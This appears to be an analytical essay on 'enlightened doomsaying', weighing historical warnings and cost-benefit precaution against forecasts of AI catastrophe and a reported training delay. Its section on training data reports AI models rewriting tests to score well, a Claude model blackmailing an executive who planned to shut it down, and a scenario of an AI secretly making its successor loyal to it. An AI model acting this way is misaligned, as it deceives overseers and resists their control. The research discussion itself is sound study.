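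A researcher could find out by working with towns that have weak flood defences. Every town would receive the same evidence about the danger and the same request to help repair the embankment on a particular Saturday. The messages would differ in two ways:

| | Ordinary warning | Account told from after the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Future presented as open | "Without repairs, the river could flood the town" | A resident imagines looking back on a flood that may never come |
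| Future presented as fixed | "The river will flood the town" | A resident looks back on a flood that was always going to come |

The researcher would count how many people turned up on the Saturday and, if there had been no flood, how many came back a year later. She would also have to ask residents whether they believed the flood was inevitable, since many would hear the second message as an exaggerated version of the first. If the stories drew more volunteers than the warnings, but presenting the flood as inevitable added nothing, then stories like that of Noah in sackcloth would be useful without Dupuy's theory of time.

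Describing a catastrophe as fated might well have a small effect on its own. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs about 1,600 people in each, or 6,400 for all four messages. Assigning whole towns to each message would require more people, because neighbours influence one another. But Dupuy is interested in what people do when they share a picture of the future, and testing isolated individuals would miss much of that.

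The fixed-future messages would also be dishonest if the researcher did not believe them. She could avoid this by explaining Dupuy's method to residents and asking them to practise it. That would be a fairer test of enlightened doomsaying, since Dupuy describes it as something a group can knowingly adopt.

### Disasters that people prevented

History also provides some evidence, but successful warnings are hard to recognise. Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated 300 billion dollars on repairs. When 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people concluded that the year-2000 bug had been a false alarm. They pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had done much less and suffered few problems.

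This was partly because those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already repaired. Some of the money was probably also wasted. But the bug was real, and a computer used by a hospital in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Engineers could also test what would happen without repairs, whereas Jonah could never learn whether Nineveh would have survived without his warning. The engineers could copy a system, set the copy's clock forward to 2000 and watch what happened. The general public saw only that 2000 began calmly, but engineers who had watched a copy fail knew that the repair had been necessary.

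The ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light, is a similar case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. The layer is now slowly recovering. Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the controls in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), and in that world about two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. But somebody who remembers the alarm of the 1980s and has heard little since could easily suppose that the scientists had exaggerated.

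In both cases people acted on conditional warnings, and they had something practical to do. Programmers could rewrite the dates, and chemical companies could develop substitutes. The American company DuPont, a leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons, came to support international limits in 1986 without having to be persuaded that the loss of the ozone layer was fated. The ozone hole does partly support Gillouard, though, since the governments signed after the damage had become visible.

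### The Doomsday Clock

*L'Horloge de la fin du monde* (Defilippi, 2021) proposes the Doomsday Clock as a successful real-world example of enlightened doomsaying. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in Chicago by physicists after the bombing of Hiroshima, first printed the Clock on its cover in 1947. Midnight stands for the end of civilisation. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because it looked right to her. The Bulletin has since moved them to reflect its judgement of the danger. They stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after tests of thermonuclear weapons, and at seventeen in 1991, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals. In 2020 the Bulletin set them at 100 seconds to midnight, and it has moved them closer since.

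Defilippi argues that the Doomsday Clock narrows the gap between knowing and believing, because it turns a complex set of nuclear, climatic and other dangers into an image that anyone can grasp. It also combines reasoning with fear. Eugene Rabinowitch, who co-founded the Bulletin, wanted to "frighten men into rationality". The Clock also makes people look at the present from the viewpoint of the end, as Noah did.

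But the Clock's hands can also move backwards, and one of the Bulletin's slogans has been "Turn Back the Clock". If people can move away from midnight, midnight is only one of several possible futures. The Clock therefore fits the ordinary picture of time that Dupuy wants to replace. It is closer to a conditional warning from a panel of experts than to a prophecy.

People may also stop responding to a permanent alarm. The Simple Pastor's *How long will our luck last?* quotes the writer Dorian Lynskey on campaigners who say that failure will destroy the world and then fail. Their listeners can either live in constant dread or decide that the campaigners exaggerated, and Lynskey thinks neither response inspires action. A deadline makes this problem worse. In September 2020 artists in Manhattan installed a Climate Clock showing seven years and 103 days until global warming became irreversible,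 so it should reach zero around the beginning of 2028. Its supporters will then have to announce that it is too late or find a new deadline. Dupuy has noticed the same pattern in the IPCC's warnings, which for many years have given the world only a few years to act. He expects people to keep saying that there is still time even on the brink of catastrophe.

Defilippi also warns that leaders could use a countdown to justify sacrificing individual freedom to collective survival. He calls the Clock successful mainly because it joins reason to emotion and has kept up with new threats, and he notes how many others have copied it. He does not measure its effect on anyone's behaviour. The record of its movements cannot show this effect, since the Bulletin moved the Clock in response to the 1991 arms treaty. The Bulletin now usually announces the time in January, so a researcher could compare donations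 to disarmament groups, or letters to politicians, in the weeks before and after each announcement.

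## How forecasts of AI catastrophe affect what happens

In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and warnings about AI have since become part of ordinary politics. Most of these warnings concern superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. People fear that such a system would pursue goals its makers did not intend and that nobody could stop it. Unlike a flood forecast, which can change how residents prepare but not how much it rains, these warnings can affect the danger itself. They reach the engineers and investors who are producing it, and they end up in the text that companies use to train new models. Some of these effects could make a catastrophe more likely.

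### What the warnings claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put their warning in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing each part, so nobody can tell which goals the training has produced. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly have different goals from people, and that it would kill everyone in pursuing them.

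Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is as grim as any prophecy, but it is conditional. They want an international ban, and if governments agree to one and humanity survives, their claim will not have turned out false. The forecast belongs to occurring time, the ordinary picture in which the future branches, so it avoids the paradox of the heeded warning. But it shares Jonah's difficulty, since nobody could check whether they were right if the ban succeeded.

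*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, looks more like a prophecy because it gives dates. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates its own research and produces an AI that secretly works against it. Late in 2027 the story branches into two endings. In one, the company presses on to stay ahead of China, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

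Kokotajlo and his colleagues have revised the dates in "AI 2027" more than once. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median estimate was already about a year later than the title, and by the end of 2025 the group expected fully automated programming around 2030 or later. Some critics treated the revisions as a failed prophecy, though forecasters are supposed to change a date when the evidence changes.

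Many experts give their forecast only as a number, p(doom), which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines as a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. There is no standard way to calculate it, and "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports figures of about 10 to 25 per cent from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI respectively. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it below 0.01 per cent. In March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

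A single estimate of the probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), can leave out what a government most needs to know. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that anyone will build a superintelligence and a 90 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. A second expert puts these chances at 90 and 20 per cent. Both have a p(doom) of 18 per cent. On the first expert's figures, a ban would give up only a 2 per cent chance of a superintelligence that spares humanity, but on the second's it would give up a 72 per cent chance, so the two could easily disagree about whether to support a ban.

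It is also rarely clear how far the published figures allow for the public's reaction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that an estimate depends partly on the quality of governance, so a figure should in principle include the effect of any laws the warnings bring about. It would then have to be a fixed point, like the hydrologist's 13.5 per cent. But nobody knows the response function for AI, and an executive who gives a round number in an interview has probably not tried to work it out.

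None of these forecasts treats the disaster as fated. Thelot (2026) suggests otherwise in *The AI Apocalypse*, which compares AI warnings with the Book of Revelation and finds in both a cataclysm that is inevitable and even necessary for paradise to arrive. That may describe some people who look forward to a technological paradise, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect nothing good to follow and want to prevent the disaster. Even in Thelot's own account, the outcome depends on whether a few technologists give the machine the right goals, so the disaster is not inevitable. Thelot also concludes that the resemblance makes the warnings less relevant to policy, but the resemblance does not show that they are wrong.

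Yudkowsky came closest to fatalism in a post dated April Fools' Day 2022, where he announced that humanity was not going to solve the problem and should try to die with dignity. But he measured dignity by how much an action improved the odds of survival, so he was still asking people to improve them.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the view that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" (quoted in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*). Dupuy hopes that much the same belief will lead people to prevent the catastrophe. He would accept part of Amodei's point, since he took from Jaspers the idea that people who are certain of war help to bring it about. He relies on epsilon, the small chance that prevention fails, to keep his own method from having that effect. Neither offers evidence about how people respond to being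 told that AI will certainly destroy them.

### Laws and company policy

Some lawmakers have repeated the warnings almost word for word. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, warned the European Parliament in September 2023 of the "risk of extinction from AI". She echoed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation. The center also helped to draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and made large companies liable for catastrophic harm. The bill concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so its supporters wanted to act before a first disaster.

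Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control, and to report serious incidents to the state. Companies have also sometimes restrained themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

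The Californian case is good evidence that warnings can influence law, because the same concerns appear in the campaigners' statements, the failed bill and the bill that passed. It is weaker evidence that warnings reduce the danger, because SB 53 makes companies explain what they are doing without restricting what they can build.

Bareis and colleagues regard this influence as harmful. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They would rather regulators looked at who owns and controls the systems already in use. Their most striking example of the warnings' political power is Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, along with the ties between Vice President JD Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. This example is less convincing, because Andreessen has attacked fears of AI doom for years, and Vance told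 a summit in Paris in 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

### Racing and selling

Vance is a better example of how a warning can encourage a race. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the scenario, a company presses on because a Chinese rival is only months behind. A reader can conclude that racing leads to disaster, or that America has a narrow lead to defend.

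Warnings also helped start the race. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They founded OpenAI that year with several others. In 2023 Altman said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, partly by interesting people in it and by helping DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became an early investor.

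In his letter, Altman took the technology as fixed, not the catastrophe. His forecast worked much like Massé's plan for French industry. If a chip maker, a power company and an AI laboratory all believe that powerful AI is coming, each has a reason to invest, and their investments help bring it about. Fatalism about the technology is widespread, and it can turn a conditional warning into a prophecy. Anyone who accepts that building a superintelligence would kill everyone, and that somebody is bound to build one, has to conclude that everyone will die.

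Critics also suspect the companies of using warnings of danger as advertising. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. The article calls the essay "a pitch deck too", because an investor who reads that a technology could destabilise civilisation also learns that it will be enormously powerful. It calls Amodei's proposed remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, too modest for someone who believes that danger may be a year or two away.

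Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is probably coming whatever the company does, so it is better to have companies that care about safety among the leaders. When a television interviewer asked Amodei about the charge of "safety theater" in November 2025, he replied that people could already verify some of the dangers, because they were things the models could do. He said that the rest depended on the future and that the company would not always be right.

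The seventeen days prove little, since investors normally spend weeks or months negotiating a deal of that size. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it profits from it. A locksmith who says that burglaries are rising may be right, though customers would be wise to check the police figures. The New Republic doesn't call the companies hypocrites but argues that they are trapped, because a firm that stopped would lose its staff to competitors and face lawsuits from its investors. This account of the pressures on them is plausible, but it comes close to the fatalism about technology that keeps the race going.

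### Forecasts in the training data

Forecasts about AI can also influence the systems they describe. Companies first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents (pretraining), then train it further to be helpful, honest and good at solving problems (post-training). The documents include novels about murderous robots and papers explaining how an AI might deceive its makers. A model that has learned from them to expect AIs to behave badly might behave badly when someone asks it to act as an AI. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what the developers intended. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, by Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), drew attention to it.

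Anthropic published an early experiment in January 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents which stated that Claude, the company's AI, often cheated to get a high score, for example by rewriting the test meant to check its code. The documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it. The rate of cheating rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent in the largest model and from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent in a model called Haiku. Documents stating that Claude never cheated lowered the rates to 3.5 and 2.9 per cent. Realistic post-training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite tests, but slight increases in milder cheating remained.

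Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. The researchers varied only the training text about AI, then asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. They had written training documents to match some of these scenarios but not the others.

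| Text used in training | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Discussion of AI on the web made these models worse, but adding more bad examples had only a small effect, and none on the scenarios without matching documents. Adding good examples had a much larger effect. After post-training, the model with the extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

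They drew some of their scenarios from *AI 2027*, including one in which an AI designing its successor can secretly make the successor loyal to it. But their results are very weak evidence of the influence of any single forecast. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text, or more than 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A 71-page scenario has perhaps 50,000 tokens, so the added text was equivalent to roughly 100,000 copies of it.

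The effect is also doubtful in larger models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test using the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The bad examples made the model choose worse in similar scenarios, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, where the model carried out tasks, good and bad examples made no consistent difference.

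Anthropic found stronger signs of the effect in one of its own products. In a 2025 test, Claude controlled a fictional company's email, discovered that an executive planned to shut it down, and often tried to blackmail him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that post-training had barely covered situations in which the model could use tools such as email, so Claude relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, probably from science fiction. When they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

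The headline of Leistner's (2026) Euronews report, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, went further than the evidence. Kutasov and colleagues showed that stories about good AI help, but nobody removed the ones about evil AI and trained Claude again. The researchers also reduced misbehaviour in such tests to almost nothing by training a model on conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas.

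The experiments suggest that what a model absorbs about AI in pretraining matters mostly where later training has left a gap. Documents can't fill every gap. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating in training as harmless and even useful to developers. The researchers hoped the documents would keep the model from becoming worse in other ways if it then learned to cheat, but it still did.

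Some people have concluded that researchers should say less. *Consider keeping your threat models private* warns that publicly describing how AI might cause harm could make AI more likely to cause it in that way. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disagrees in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does, that one more story adds very little to the training data, and that companies could leave such texts out if the effect turned out to matter. It compares relying on silence to getting into a self-driving car that chooses its destination from all human writing, and then begging people not to write about Death Valley.

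They have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the argument about filtering is good. A company can keep a warning out of its training data without keeping it from the public, and secrecy would also hide the danger from people who might fix it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) adds that although writing about future superintelligence focuses heavily on misalignment, gradual AI development would also give each new model plentiful evidence of how its predecessors behaved, which is reassuring as long as they behave well.

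The form of a warning may matter too. Many of the documents that helped in Tice and colleagues' experiment described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. An account in Noah's manner, looking back from 2100 on an inevitable AI takeover, would contain no such choice. Nobody has compared the two forms, but if pretraining has any influence, a story that includes the choice seems safer to publish.

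### Letting AI fail early

Even a warning that leads to better safety work could do harm, according to an argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, they imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't keep her from falling, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now than to let her fall from higher up.

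They apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen at some point. They count a failure as serious if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

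It follows that they should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not make the instruments more dangerous.

Many people would reject the first premise because it resembles Dupuy's fated catastrophe, but the argument does not depend entirely on certainty. Suppose that without a safety measure, an AI is sure to fail early and kill 10,000 people, while with it there is a 60 per cent chance of a later failure. If the later failure would kill 15,000 people, the measure saves 1,000 lives on average. If it would kill a million, the measure causes 590,000 more deaths on average, and would be worth having only if it cut the chance of the later failure below 1 per cent.

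Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, such as the programmers who write it and the regulators who enforce it. Safety also requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage without it. And even if safety and danger grew at the same rate on average, danger would sometimes pull ahead, and the later this happened, the worse the results would be.

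A weakness of the argument is that it considers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They accept this, but reply that an early AI disaster might lead people to protect themselves against a larger one.

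Whether an early disaster prevents later ones depends on how people react to it. The climber's broken bones help her only if they keep her off the mountain. If an AI killed 10,000 people and companies kept building stronger systems, the later disasters would still happen.

Some people expect an early accident to make the world take AI risk seriously. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found six speakers who reasoned that people do not feel the danger and that the lack of a past catastrophe makes them complacent. Dupuy similarly thinks near misses gave the nuclear threat its force. But the Cuban missile crisis frightened the world without starting a war, whereas the accidents Cappelen and colleagues discuss involve thousands of deaths. Small accidents can also reassure people, as near misses sometimes did in the hurricane experiments.

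Researchers can make the danger vivid without anyone dying, much as engineers did when they tested for the year-2000 bug. The blackmail test did this for AI: a real model wrote the threats, but the company and the executive were fictional. Sceptics can dismiss such a test as staged, and some will be convinced only by an accident. But a test shows developers a problem they can fix, and they can repeat it to check the repair.

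The climber's friends could also persuade her to come down, which for AI would mean restricting its development. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument might support policies such as bans on some kinds of AI research and limits on hardware. Their argument counts against safety work mainly when that work is used to justify continuing AI development. They also point out that an AI that seems safe will attract more money and so advance faster. A company's reputation for caution may speed up development in the same way, even if the caution is sincere.

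### Dupuy on artificial intelligence

Dupuy wrote a book on cybernetics, the postwar study of control in machines and living things that helped give rise to AI. But he does not appear to have commented on the forecasts of AI catastrophe published since 2023, and no published work seems to apply enlightened doomsaying to them.

The nearest link comes from Žižek. His article on the open letter, *The post-human desert* (The Jordan Times, 2023), quotes an older passage by Dupuy on the convergence of robotics, genetics, AI and other technologies. Dupuy says the new technologies aim at "non-mastery" and that the engineer of the future will be a sorcerer's apprentice by choice. He rejects the common view that people have lost control of technology by mistake and need to regain it.

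This describes one aspect of modern AI rather well. Developers choose to train systems whose abilities they cannot fully predict, because training works better than writing every rule by hand. But they also spend a lot of money trying to understand and control the results, so non-mastery is more a drawback they accept than a goal they pursue. The passage is hard to combine with Dupuy's account of nuclear war, in which the catastrophe happens by accident. If engineers deliberately build what they cannot control, a prophet applying Dupuy's method to AI would have to warn people about that decision as well as about an accident.

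## Doomsaying and cost-benefit precaution applied to an AI decision

Engineers who build a system that may be impossible to control also choose when to build it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). No accident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

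Nobody appears to have compared Dupuy's method with cost-benefit precaution on a decision of this kind. The comparison below is original analysis, and its figures are illustrative except those with a named source.

### What six weeks buys

The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's estimate in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use methods that were not ready in November.

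Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since the delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead and still hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this rule, if the company follows it, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days, but they calculate that 60 days would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, far short of the "extra year or two" he had hoped for in September. Neither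 wait would cause a long delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimate and Gould and Bostock's both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other.

Extra time is only part of the benefit. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. Their work could reduce the risk more than a two- or three-day wait would. But Anthropic could have moved them without delaying training, so the delay itself adds protection only by letting them finish some of the work before training starts.

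### A worked calculation

Let the world's output in one year be 1. Suppose that human extinction would cost 50, as much as fifty years of output, and that getting more capable AI a year later would cost 0.05. If the delay lowers the probability of extinction by *d*, it is worth having when

50 × *d* > 0.05,

which means that *d* must be more than 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. A delay that cuts the risk from 5 per cent to 4.8 per cent passes this test, and one that cuts it to 4.95 per cent fails.

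The figure of 50 is probably too low, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American agencies value a life at about $10 million, while output per person is about $85,000 a year, so one life is worth about 118 years of one person's output. The table shows how the required reduction in risk changes with the two costs.

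| Assumption | Cost of extinction | Cost of a year's delay | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 50 | 0.05 | 0.1 points |
| American value of a life | 118 | 0.05 | 0.04 points |
| Future generations count heavily | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.001 points |
| AI is ten times as beneficial | 50 | 0.5 | 1 point |

Whether a delay can achieve such a reduction depends on the initial risk. If the risk is 10 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile on the starting figures when it removes more than a hundredth of that risk. If the risk is below 0.01 per cent, as LeCun thinks, no delay can be worthwhile, because even removing all of it would fall short of the 0.1-point reduction needed.

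The calculation also shows when to stop waiting. Suppose the first year of safety work cuts the risk by 1 point and each further year cuts it by half as much as the year before. The fourth year then cuts the risk by 0.125 points, which is just enough to justify the wait. A fifth would cut it by only about 0.06 points, so training should start after four years.

If Anthropic's actual delay makes powerful AI arrive two and a half days later, the loss is only about 0.00034, and the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 7 in a million. Nobody can estimate a change in risk that small. But a critic of the delay would have to argue that six weeks of work on security and alignment achieves almost nothing, or that the delay makes some other danger worse.

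This leaves out Anthropic's own losses, most of which are gains for its competitors. Investors do not seem to have expected a large loss, since ABC News reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, because the shares had been trading for only eleven days and could have risen for other reasons.

### Jones's models of growth and extinction

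In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones studies the larger choice between using advanced AI and doing without it. In the first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. People today value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption, so a 1 per cent risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent they gain, so they should use the AI. A 2 per cent risk is equivalent to losing 12 per cent, so they should switch it off immediately.

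As people grow richer, they have more to lose, so at some point they should stop running the AI even if the risk stays at 1 per cent. That point depends on their *risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. Under *logarithmic utility*, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being has a ceiling, they should stop much sooner. With a commonly used risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk.

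Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt AI. He uses it to find the largest extinction risk worth taking, compared with a world that grows at 2 per cent a year without AI. He considers fast growth, unlimited wealth, and a medical revolution that halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the deaths |
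|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The figure of 7.1 per cent reflects a ceiling on well-being. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's assumptions put the value of a year of life at 6 units today and 7 with unlimited wealth. At those values, the gain from 6 to 7 justifies at most a one in seven chance of death. Ordinary growth would bring part of the improvement anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 per cent.

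Longer lives change the answer much more than wealth does, because their value has no such ceiling. A person who may die of cancer or in an AI catastrophe wants the lowest total chance of dying. Jones adds that many people think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and they would accept less risk of it.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, so these limits do not show that Anthropic should have started training in November. A one-year delay would forgo the benefit of longer lives for only that year. On his figures, about one person in 200 would die that year because of the delay. If each of those deaths counts as much as one person's share of the loss from extinction, they raise the cost of the delay by 0.25, to 0.30. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.6 percentage points. That threshold is probably too high,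 since most of those people would be old and would lose fewer years than the average person. So someone who would accept a 29 per cent risk rather than live without AI for ever should still wait a year to reduce that risk by 1 point.

Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower, but he does not model this. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds pauses to his model. A corrected version from August 2025 fixes an error in the code and recommends a pause in some cases.

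In the paper on spending, Jones assumes that people will build AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He starts from a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable risk. On these assumptions, people who cared only about themselves should spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was small or the spending did little to reduce it. The large average therefore depends on safety spending being fairly effective, which nobody has shown.

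The cost of waiting may also be lower than the 10 per cent growth figure suggests. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the economy has many "weak links", tasks that still need people and hold back everything else, and that the largest gains will come only after AI can do nearly all of them. A criminal who uses AI to attack a single weak link, such as the financial system, could do great damage long before then.

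### What a doomsayer would add

In November, a follower of Dupuy could have asked Anthropic's managers to imagine looking back from 2050, after an AI had taken control, on the training run they were about to start. Managers who had long accepted a 10 or 20 per cent chance of disaster as a figure in a report might have begun to think of the disaster as something that would happen to their children. They would have had a reason to act immediately, and researchers and security staff who usually compete for money and computing power would have had a common aim.

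The speech would not have helped them decide what to do, how long to wait or how much to give up. They could have delayed the model, protected its weights better, stopped building such models or asked for a law, and any of these would have been a sincere response. The speech also would not have helped them decide in January whether to resume, because the doomsayer needs people to keep the catastrophe in mind and could give the same speech every January.

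Many people now arguing about the delay already believe in the danger but disagree about the remedy. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

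Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver has to stop. The image is frightening and easy to grasp, much like Noah's sackcloth. But more fear would not settle whether to stop, which depends on how far away the edge is, whether the fog will lift, and whether there are other cars behind.

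Doomsaying is more useful to people who have heard the warnings but do not take them seriously, such as a minister who has read a report on AI risk and filed it away. Even if it alarmed the minister, an official would still have to turn that alarm into a policy.

### Where the two methods differ

Expert estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Cost-benefit analysis can combine them, as Rendall did for the homeowner with two advisers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that LeCun's figure of 0.01 per cent is right and a 10 per cent chance that the true risk is 10 per cent. The combined risk is about 1 per cent, so on the starting figures a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes more than a tenth of that risk. Doomsaying avoids the argument about numbers, which is useful when people use that argument as an excuse to do nothing. But it requires everyone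 to treat the catastrophe as coming, which LeCun would refuse to do.

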